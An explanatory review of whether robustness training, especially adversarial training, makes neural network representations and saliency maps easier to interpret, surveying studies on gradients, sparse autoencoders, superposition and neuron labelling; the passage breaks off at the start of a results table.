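# Does training for robustness make neural representations harder to interpret?

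## Robustness training and the ways of measuring interpretability

Robustness training is a family of methods for keeping a neural network's behaviour stable when its inputs, surroundings or internal activity are disturbed. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a network computes and how. Robustness training changes a network's internals as well as its behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether the changed network is easier or harder to understand. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about the word "interpretable", which covers at least six different measurements.

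A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted a photograph's pixel values by .007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result, in which the altered picture looks the same to a person but the classifier's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon".

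The fast gradient sign method computes whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the loss (the sign of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input), then moves the pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such small steps add up. If a neuron sums *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε*mn*, which grows with *n* even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a step of 0.007 in each can shift the sum by roughly a thousand times the size of a typical weight.

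### Four kinds of robustness training

Adversarial training turns these attacks into training material. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as one formula, which for a perturbation limit ε is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, the input *x* has the correct label *y*, and δ is an alteration whose size may not exceed ε. The inner maximum is the loss *L* under the most damaging alteration. The expectation averages that loss over the data, and the outer minimum selects the weights θ that make the average as low as possible. The inner problem has no simple exact solution for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. They altered each image in several small steps to increase the loss, bringing the alteration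 back within the limit after each step, and then trained on the result as on any other image. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, still classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount such as .007, so attacks on language models change the vectors into which the model turns its words. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained the small language model GPT-2 Small against this kind of attack, using a weighted mix of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack.

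Data augmentation adds copies of the training examples, altered in ways that the network will plausibly meet in use. For example, a photograph of a cat might be shifted a few pixels to the left, which still leaves a photograph of a cat. Adversarial inputs hardly ever occur naturally, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, but they are useful because they expose flaws. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) discusses a popular view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" data augmentation because it always picks the most confusing change. The paper's experiments support this view only in part. Adversarial training could raise accuracy on ordinary pictures when there were few training images, but it lowered accuracy with the full training set.

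Domain randomisation trains a model on simulated scenes that vary at random. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used only labelled images from a simulator to train detectors that locate objects on a real table from one camera. They gave every simulated scene random, unrealistic textures, random lights, a slightly different camera position and up to ten distracting objects. The detectors located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. According to *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020), data augmentation edits the image after the simulator has produced it, while domain randomisation can vary the simulated scene itself. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains why this should work. It divides a scene into what matters for the answer, such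 as an object's pose, and what does not, such as its texture. If training averages the loss over many textures while the right answer stays the same, it favours predictions that ignore texture. Adversarial training uses the worst-case variation instead of an average over random ones.

Noise injection, the crudest of the four methods, adds random disturbance to the inputs or to the activity inside the network. The usual internal form is dropout, which removes each neuron with a fixed probability at each training step. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) describes it as a guard against overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random pixel noise gave little or no protection against small adversarial changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same size as the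 adversarial changes left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes push a neuron's sum up about as often as down, so they mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all push it in the same direction. A result about one kind of robustness training therefore need not hold for another.

### Features and how to look for them

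For a given input, each neuron in a layer outputs a number called its activation. The list of activations is the layer's representation of that input, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats a network's features (the properties of the input that it represents) as directions in that space. If stripes have one direction and wheels another, the representation of an image with both is the sum of the two directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A famous piece of evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

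This is a working hypothesis with exceptions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) cites evidence that transformers, the networks behind language models, arrange some features on circles or helices instead of single lines. A feature also doesn't have to be something a person would recognise. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining features as human concepts because AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might discover an important chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

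Directions come without labels, so researchers need a way of finding them. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that takes the first network's activations as its input. In the plain version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use, an encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a longer code *z*, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the code:

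$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, a candidate feature, and $z_i$ is the strength with which it is active. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the code's entries multiplied by λ, which keeps all but a few entries inactive at a time. Using this method, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a direction that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than the score for any other token, which makes sense because "s" often follows an apostrophe, as in "let's".

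A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding the right feature directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and tested four SAE designs on them. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were far rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. On real language models, SAEs with partly random, frozen components scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Any claim that robustness training adds or removes features has the same problem if it relies on an SAE.

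### Six meanings of "interpretable"

1. *Readable gradients*: a map of the pixels that affect the loss most looks, to a person, like the object in the picture and not like static.
2. *Nameable neurons* are active in the places where a person would see some concept that has a name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each neuron with 1,197 labelled visual concepts and counted it as a detector if the overlap of the two regions exceeded 4% of their combined area.
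3. A layer has *little superposition* when it stores few features relative to its dimensions. Beyond one feature per dimension the directions must overlap, and one active feature then sends a false signal to others (interference).
4. A *monosemantic neuron* responds to one feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones, so its activity is ambiguous.
5. *Disentangled factors* are the ideal that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe: a change in one factor behind the data, say the position of an object, changes one part of the representation and nothing else.
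6. *Small faithful circuits*: a circuit is a part of the network that suffices for some behaviour, and its faithfulness is the share of that behaviour it reproduces. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one of 26 attention heads, components that move information between words, with which GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

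Some of these are closely related but distinct. A neuron may respond to exactly one feature that nobody has a word for, which makes it monosemantic but not nameable. Naming a neuron also leaves open what it does, because, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues, matching neurons to concepts does not show whether the network uses them for those concepts. Disentanglement itself has several measures, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that they do not always agree.

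Suppose a layer has just two neurons, A and B, that carry two features, stripes and wheels. A outputs stripes plus wheels, and B outputs stripes minus wheels. A zebra gives A = 1 and B = 1, and a bicycle gives A = 1 and B = −1. The next layer can recover stripes from half the sum of A and B, and wheels from half the difference. The two feature directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. The network therefore scores perfectly on the third meaning, but it fails completely on the fourth because neither neuron can be labeled with a single feature. Neuron A, for example, has the same output for a zebra and a bicycle.

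Bau and colleagues did the same to a real network, a version of the image classifier AlexNet that recognises places. They randomly rotated the representation in a layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that had a unit detecting them fell by 80%. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network computes exactly the same function as the original, so its input gradients are also identical. Readable gradients in a robust network are therefore not enough to show that its neurons are any easier to name.

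Robustness also has more than one measure. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares small digit classifiers under three adversarial training regimes. It reports that ranking the defences by accuracy under attack can give the opposite order from ranking them by the stability of the internal representation.

### Two opposed expectations

The hopeful expectation starts from the features that ordinary networks rely on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted alteration to the input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. To show that such features exist, they altered each training image imperceptibly so that a standard network took it for some other class,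 then relabelled the image as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a fresh network trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the imperceptible patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

Adversarial training penalises reliance on these patterns, since an attacker can reverse them, so the features that remain should be closer to what people can see. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations of a standard network that look sensible to people may hide features the network depends on, so producing explanations that are both meaningful and accurate must start with how the network is trained. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) adds that a network with fewer features to store should also need less superposition.

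Two papers give reasons for caution about this argument. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are closely tied to recognisable ones and may be more interpretable than they appear. If so, discarding them also discards some interpretable information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data and are blind spots of one particular set of weights, so removing these blind spots need not remove any uninterpretable feature.

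The opposite expectation comes from considering how a network withstands damage. If neurons drop out at random, a network that stores a piece of information in only one neuron loses it whenever that neuron drops out. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) therefore expect moderate noise to favour redundant codes, which spread each piece of information over many neurons and so discourage monosemantic ones. They leave open whether the layer as a whole might become easier to read. Their argument concerns noise, but adversarial training raises a similar concern. Elimadi, in the work on GPT-2 Small, suggests that it could make circuits harder to recover through redundancy and compensatory pathways. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images,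 and a larger network gives an investigator more to read.

The two expectations are less opposed than they seem, because the first is about which features a network keeps and the second is about where it keeps them. A network might keep only features that people recognise but spread each one across a hundred neurons. Its gradients could then be quite readable even though people couldn't interpret its individual neurons.

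## Input gradients and saliency maps in robust image classifiers

The strongest evidence that robustness training helps people understand a network concerns its gradients. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The input gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the score would rise if that value alone rose slightly. For a small change δ to an image *x*, the slopes predict the new score:

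$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A saliency map shows the slope of a class score with respect to each input pixel, with steeper slopes drawn as brighter pixels. Some researchers use the slopes of the loss instead. The fast gradient sign method, an attack on classifiers, also starts from the slopes of the loss, so an attack on a classifier and an explanation of it can use the same numbers.

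An ordinary classifier's saliency map looks like static. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained classifiers produce maps in which people can see the object, although the training objective contains no term for this. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) describe two later findings, both from 2019, in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* One group used a robust classifier to draw rudimentary pictures by changing an image step by step along the gradient of a chosen class. Another found readable gradients in classifiers made robust with random noise instead of attacks, and coined the name "perceptually aligned gradients".

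The effect also appears in face recognition. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows gradients of adversarially trained classifiers that trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face. It also cites evidence that such gradients aid model inversion, an attack that uses a classifier to reconstruct the faces it learned to recognise.

### A linear classifier under attack

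A linear classifier answers +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is this sum multiplied by the correct answer *y*, so a positive margin means that the classifier is right. Suppose an attacker may move every input by at most ε. Against a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method is the most damaging attack, and it reduces the margin to

$$y\,(w\cdot x)-\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

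Suppose one input points to the correct class with an average signal of 1, and a hundred others do so with an average signal of 0.1 each. Every input has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Together, the hundred weak inputs are exactly as informative as the strong one. The best ordinary classifier weights each input in proportion to its signal, with 1 for the strong input and 0.1 for each weak one. Its average margin is 2, and it is right about 92% of the time.

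With ε = 0.2, the attacker can reduce the strong input's signal from 1 to 0.8. Each weak input's signal goes from 0.1 to −0.1, so it points to the wrong class. The weights add up to 11, so the average margin falls by 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, from 2 to −0.2, and accuracy drops to about 44%. Adversarial training therefore reduces all hundred weak weights to zero, leaving a classifier that uses only the strong input. This classifier is right 84% of the time on ordinary data and 79% of the time under attack.

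The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. Before adversarial training, the saliency map shows one bright pixel and a hundred faint ones, and the faint ones hold ten elevenths of the total weight. Afterwards, it shows only the bright one. The map is cleaner because the classifier has stopped using half of the evidence, which lowers its accuracy on unattacked images by eight percentage points.

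Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer. They studied a close variant of adversarial training and let the data and the number of neurons grow while ε shrank towards zero. In that limit, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers possible, the one with the smallest average sum of absolute slopes, balanced against a measure of the network's complexity. Penalising absolute slopes favours slopes of exactly zero, which is why most of the map is dark. In their experiments with deeper networks, gradients also became sparser as the attacks used in training became stronger, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Even weak attacks, which left accuracy about the same, made the gradients sparser.

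This reasoning depends on how the training limits the attacker. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole alteration instead of to each pixel, training penalizes the Euclidean length of the gradient, a penalty that doesn't favour zeros. Lunk and colleagues found that training against such attacks did not make gradients sparser by Hoyer sparsity, one of the two measures they used. Srinivas and colleagues nevertheless found readable gradients in networks trained against this kind of attack, so a gradient can be readable without being especially sparse. The linear example explains why clutter disappears, but not why the remaining pixels look like a dog.

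### Why the object appears

Most possible grids of pixels look like static. Real photographs occupy only a thin, curved surface in the space of all grids. Researchers call this surface the image manifold. A small step along it turns one plausible photograph into another, while a step off it adds static.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, proposed that adversarial training brings gradients closer to the image manifold. To test this, they trained a generative network to compress and rebuild images, and measured each image's distance from the manifold by how much it differed from its rebuilt version. They ran the test on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers produced images closer to the manifold than attacks on ordinary classifiers did, and stronger attacks during training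 reduced the distance further.

Their explanation concerns the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. For a linear boundary, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves that the shortest change that reaches it runs at a right angle to it, along the weight vector, and has length

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

where *b* is a constant that the classifier adds to its sum. In deep networks too, Kim and colleagues note, the gradient of the loss is generally at a right angle to the boundary. This is true of ordinary and robust classifiers alike, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. What can differ is the way the boundary leans. Photographs hardly vary at all in some directions, and a boundary can tilt in those directions without misclassifying any of them. The gradient then points off the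 manifold. Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. They reproduced the effect with two elongated clouds of points in a plane, but they left a theoretical justification and deeper experiments to later work.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, used the same distance formula differently. If *b* is zero, the distance equals the length of *x* times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*. An image of a given length is therefore hardest to attack when the weights point in the same direction as the image, which means that the saliency map resembles the picture. They call this resemblance alignment, and measured it on 16 classifiers trained on digits and on an ImageNet network fine-tuned at different strengths of regularisation. The median alignment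 rose with the median robustness, although on digits it eventually levelled off.

The relation did not hold for individual photographs in ImageNet, where Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation between the network's robustness on a photograph and how well its saliency map aligned with that photograph. They attributed this to the network being far from linear. Alignment also has a more basic weakness as an account of readability, because a map that resembled the whole picture would include the background, whereas a useful map should show mainly what distinguishes the class.

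Srinivas and colleagues separated the parts of an image that carry information about the class from the parts that don't. They proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie along a "signal manifold" made only of the informative parts. They also proved that, for very small random noise, the share of the output's squared change that comes from off-manifold noise equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A network is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradients lie along the manifold.

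This equivalence alone mostly restates the puzzle, and their argument about training is more useful. Robustness penalties treat all directions alike, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog. Reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy, while reducing sensitivity off the manifold does not, so off-manifold sensitivity should disappear first.

Srinivas and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths. They judged the readability of each gradient by comparing it with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned which small changes make a noisy picture more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked, and then fell once the networks had begun to lose sensitivity to changes along the data manifold as well as off it. Accuracy dropped steeply at the same time. They also added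 an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. Both an ordinary and a robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust one.

Of these explanations, off-manifold robustness has the best support because it correctly predicted the order in which the two sensitivities would fall. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that it still lacks a rigorous account of why training behaves this way. There is also some evidence against applying it broadly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions in which natural images vary with those of a model's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of all inputs that the model assigns to a class. The match was no better than chance for ordinary models and only slightly better for the most robust ones. Both results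 could be true if robustness training improves a classifier's gradients near real photographs but the classifier still assigns a huge range of unnatural images to each class. A readable saliency map for one photograph would then reveal little about how the network behaves on images far from it.

### Do readable maps show what the network uses?

A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong. Kim and colleagues give the example of Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the gradient to produce sharp pictures. Later work proved that these pictures partially reconstruct the input and are unrelated to the network's decision.

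Unmodified gradients can mislead too. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. This is possible because the ordinary loss depends on the outputs at the training images, not on the gradients there. Adversarial training evaluates the loss throughout a small neighbourhood of each image, so it does constrain the gradients, which gives some reason to expect them to be more faithful in robust networks.

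*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested this expectation. The researchers ranked the pixels in each image by the size of their gradients. They trained one new network on images that kept only the top *k* per cent of pixels, with the rest blanked, and another on images that kept only the bottom *k* per cent. If large gradients mark the important pixels, the first network should be more accurate. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

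On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, ordinary networks had negative scores whenever *k* was below 40%, which means the pixels with the smallest slopes were more useful than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores, and stronger attacks in training raised them further. On photographs of house numbers, simple ordinary networks already scored above zero, but robust ones scored about 10 to 30 percentage points higher when *k* was 10%.

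A newly trained network can reveal which pixels contain information about the class, but the original network might use different ones. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed, uninformative pattern. Ordinary and robust classifiers both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so neither kind relied on it. Yet the gradients of the ordinary classifiers highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust ones highlighted only the digit.

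The mistake disappeared when the digit was always at the top. Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, because the map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that leakage can occur in very wide networks with one hidden layer, using a simplified dataset in which the signal appears in one of several positions. The gradient is equally large at all of these positions, including those that are empty in the given image. This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training can make a gradient more accurate as well as better looking.

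Kim and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR-10. They removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels, retrained, and compared the result with random removal. In all but one of their combinations of training and measurement, the gradients became more informative as the training attacks became stronger. Classifiers with more informative gradients also tended to be less accurate on ordinary images.

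These results are about gradients, but there are other ways to make a saliency map. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on 12 ImageNet classifiers. Three used input gradients, two used the activity of the network's last convolutional layer, and four altered or hid parts of the image to see how the score changed. One test checked whether the map's brightest pixel was inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Another measured how well a box derived from the map overlapped with the human one.

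Robust classifiers did significantly better on both tests with the gradient methods, but not with the other six, which include the best methods. Across ten networks, half of them robust, Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, averaged 62% on the overlap test, compared with 47% for the plain gradient. Someone who already uses Grad-CAM would therefore gain little from adversarial training and would lose a lot of accuracy. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, was 76% accurate with ordinary training and 56% accurate with adversarial training. Both tests also treat the object as the correct region for a map to highlight, so a faithful map will fail them if the network relies on the background.

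Two popular tests avoid this assumption by measuring the network's confidence. Deletion removes the brightest pixels first, and a map does well if confidence falls quickly. Insertion adds the brightest pixels to a blank image, and a map does well if confidence rises quickly. Nourelahi and colleagues found that robust networks always did better on Deletion and ordinary ones always did better on Insertion. This is probably because robust networks are less confident to begin with (0.56 on average for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the ordinary one), which lowers both curves regardless of the maps. The correlation between a network's average confidence and its average Deletion score was 0.88. Any claim about robust networks that relies on only one of these tests is therefore suspect.

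Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured faithfulness with a different test, ROAD, which removes a map's highest-ranked pixels and records how much accuracy falls. Higher scores are better. They tested both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The table shows each measure for ordinary training first and adversarial training second.

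| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | ROAD, plain gradient | ROAD, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The plain gradient hardly became more faithful, though Integrated Gradients improved on two of the three datasets. This effect is much weaker than the one Shah and colleagues reported. An important difference between the tests is that Shah and colleagues retrained a network on the altered images, while ROAD involves no retraining.

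Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain-gradient maps of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for "sufficient information to understand the model's decision" was 2.08 for ordinary networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. Trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. This increase was far larger than was justified, because on these datasets the faithfulness of the maps barely changed and the networks became about ten percentage points less accurate.

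When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to an image, the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinarily trained networks. But relative to changes in the network's output, they were less stable on all three datasets. A map could change noticeably even when the predicted class stayed the same and the scores barely moved. Blurring the activity in an early layer during adversarial training partly corrected this. Of the students, 58% chose the resulting maps as the easiest to understand, 27% chose those from adversarial training alone, and 15% chose those from ordinary training.

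### Training for readable gradients

If robustness makes gradients readable, training a network to have readable gradients might make it robust. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early attempt, which used a training penalty to make classifiers' input gradients smoother. These classifiers were significantly more accurate than undefended ones on adversarial examples designed to fool other models. Adversarial examples designed to fool the penalised classifiers also fooled human subjects, as one would expect if the attacker had to make an image actually look like another class.

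It isn't a clean test of whether readability causes robustness, though, because readability could be a by-product. A gradient penalty of this kind acts on the gradients whether or not anyone can read them, and smaller gradients directly limit how much a small change to the image can alter the output.

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) took readable saliency maps from an adversarially trained network and used them as targets for a new one. They trained the new network's gradients to point in the same direction as the targets and to stay small. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this made networks more robust than penalizing only the size of the gradients. The direction of the gradient therefore seems to matter for robustness as well as its size.

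Because the targets came from a robust network, the new network might just be copying that network's robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that they got better results with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image and gives more readable maps. The improvement was largest for strong attacks and for attacks of a different type from those used to train the first network. This supports their case but doesn't rule out copying, because SmoothGrad maps also contain information about how the robust network behaves around each image, and so may simply be better at passing on its robustness.

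A stronger test would use readable targets that don't come from a robust network. Noack and colleagues describe a method that comes close to this, training a network so that its gradients contain enough information to reconstruct a natural image. The network became robust to some attacks, especially with a little adversarial training added, but it was unclear whether people would find it easier to interpret.

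## What single neurons respond to in robust image classifiers

Input gradients show which pixels affect a network's answer, but not what its individual neurons respond to. One way to find out is feature visualisation. A researcher picks a neuron, starts from a photograph or random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. If the neuron responds to stripes, stripes should appear in the image.

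This usually fails on an ordinary classifier. The activation rises, but the picture still looks like the starting image or turns into an abstract pattern, because many tiny pixel changes can together excite a neuron without forming a recognisable object, as in an adversarial example. Researchers therefore add image priors, which are rules that favour natural-looking pictures. One rule randomly shifts and rotates the image between steps, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after the image moves can build up. The pictures improve, but it becomes hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the neuron and how much from the rule.

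### Pictures without priors

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) visualised neurons without adding priors about what the images should look like. They compared the last layer before the class scores in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. In the robust version, changing an image only to raise a neuron's activation produced patterns that people could recognise. A given neuron produced the same pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. By stopping the process early, they could add a single feature, such as stripes or red limbs, to a photograph without changing the rest.

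They also tried representation inversion, which looks for an image with a given representation. It starts from a source image $x_1$ and searches for the change δ that brings its representation as close as possible to that of a target image $x_2$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

Here *R*(*x*) is the representation of *x* in that layer. With the ordinary network, the resulting image had almost the same representation as the target but still looked like the source. With the robust network, it looked like the target, even when the search started from noise or the target belonged to a class absent from training. Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the image could differ from the source. Matching the target's representation took only a small change in the ordinary network, but in the robust network it took a change much larger than the attacks used in training.

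Two images with similar representations in a robust network therefore tend to look alike. This is a property of the whole layer, and we can't infer from it what single neurons respond to. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated an AlexNet layer, which removed most of its concept detectors. The same rotation would not change any inversion result, because it preserves the distance between every pair of representations.

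Feature visualisation examines one neuron at a time by following input gradients, which adversarial training makes more readable. A clear picture could therefore come from those gradients even if the neuron is not a meaningful unit. Visualising random combinations of neurons in the same way would help test this. If those pictures were just as clear, the clarity of the single-neuron pictures would be no reason to think that neurons are meaningful units.

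A second problem is that a visualisation shows only what activates a neuron most. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for a zebra's stripes and 8 for a wheel. A visualisation that reaches the maximum will always show stripes. But if wheels are a hundred times as common as zebras in the photographs, nearly all of the neuron's activity comes from wheels, and the picture gives the wrong idea of what the neuron contributes. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that feature visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable.

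### Labels for neurons

Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' method, matches neurons to labelled concepts without using synthetic pictures. In these classifiers, it treats each channel as a unit. A channel applies the same neuron at every position in an image, so its activations form a map that can be compared with the labelled regions. If a dog covers 100 pixels and the channel is active on 80 pixels, 60 of them on the dog, the two regions share 60 pixels and cover 120 together, so the channel's score for "dog" is 60 divided by 120, or 0.5.

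Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, applied this method to ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They scored every channel in the tested layers on about 1,400 concepts and labelled it with the concept it matched best. In all three, adversarial training increased the number of colour and texture detectors and reduced the number of object detectors. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. The remaining object labels also shifted towards simple objects. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog channels and 13 fewer cat channels than the ordinary one, but 40 more channels for sky and 12 more for ceilings.

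Robust channels also responded to slightly fewer concepts on average. Chen and colleagues counted how many concepts each channel in AlexNet matched with a score of at least 0.01, and the average was 26.1 in the standard network and 22.4 in the robust one. ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. This is only weak evidence that robust neurons are closer to monosemantic, because a channel that matches 22 concepts is still far from having one meaning. Many of the matches must also be very loose, since the threshold is a quarter of the 4% that Bau and colleagues required of a detector.

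A person can check the label "blue" for a simple neuron more easily than the label "dog" for a more complex one. But the network still has to recognise dogs, and if fewer channels do so alone, it must rely more on combinations of channels, which an investigator then has to trace. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a robust network needs more neurons than an ordinary one to perform the same task, since each neuron computes a more restricted function. This fits the finding by Mądry and colleagues that robust classifiers have to be larger.

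### Shapes without shape detectors

Robust networks rely on shape much more than ordinary ones do, despite having so many colour and texture detectors. Chen and colleagues showed this with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When a network's answer matched one of the two cues, it matched the shape 25% of the time on average for ordinary networks and 67% for robust ones.

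Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the same thing by damaging one cue at a time. They damaged texture by repainting photographs in the style of random paintings, or by pushing every colour value towards its minimum or maximum (saturation), which leaves mainly outlines. They damaged shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares.

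Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, which could affect the comparison. Zhang and Zhu therefore included an underfitted network, trained on ordinary images but only about as accurate as a robust one. The table gives their results for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. The robust network in the table was trained against the strongest of their attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. Accuracy on altered images is measured only on photographs that the network classified correctly before they were altered.

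| Test images | Ordinary | Underfitted | Robust |
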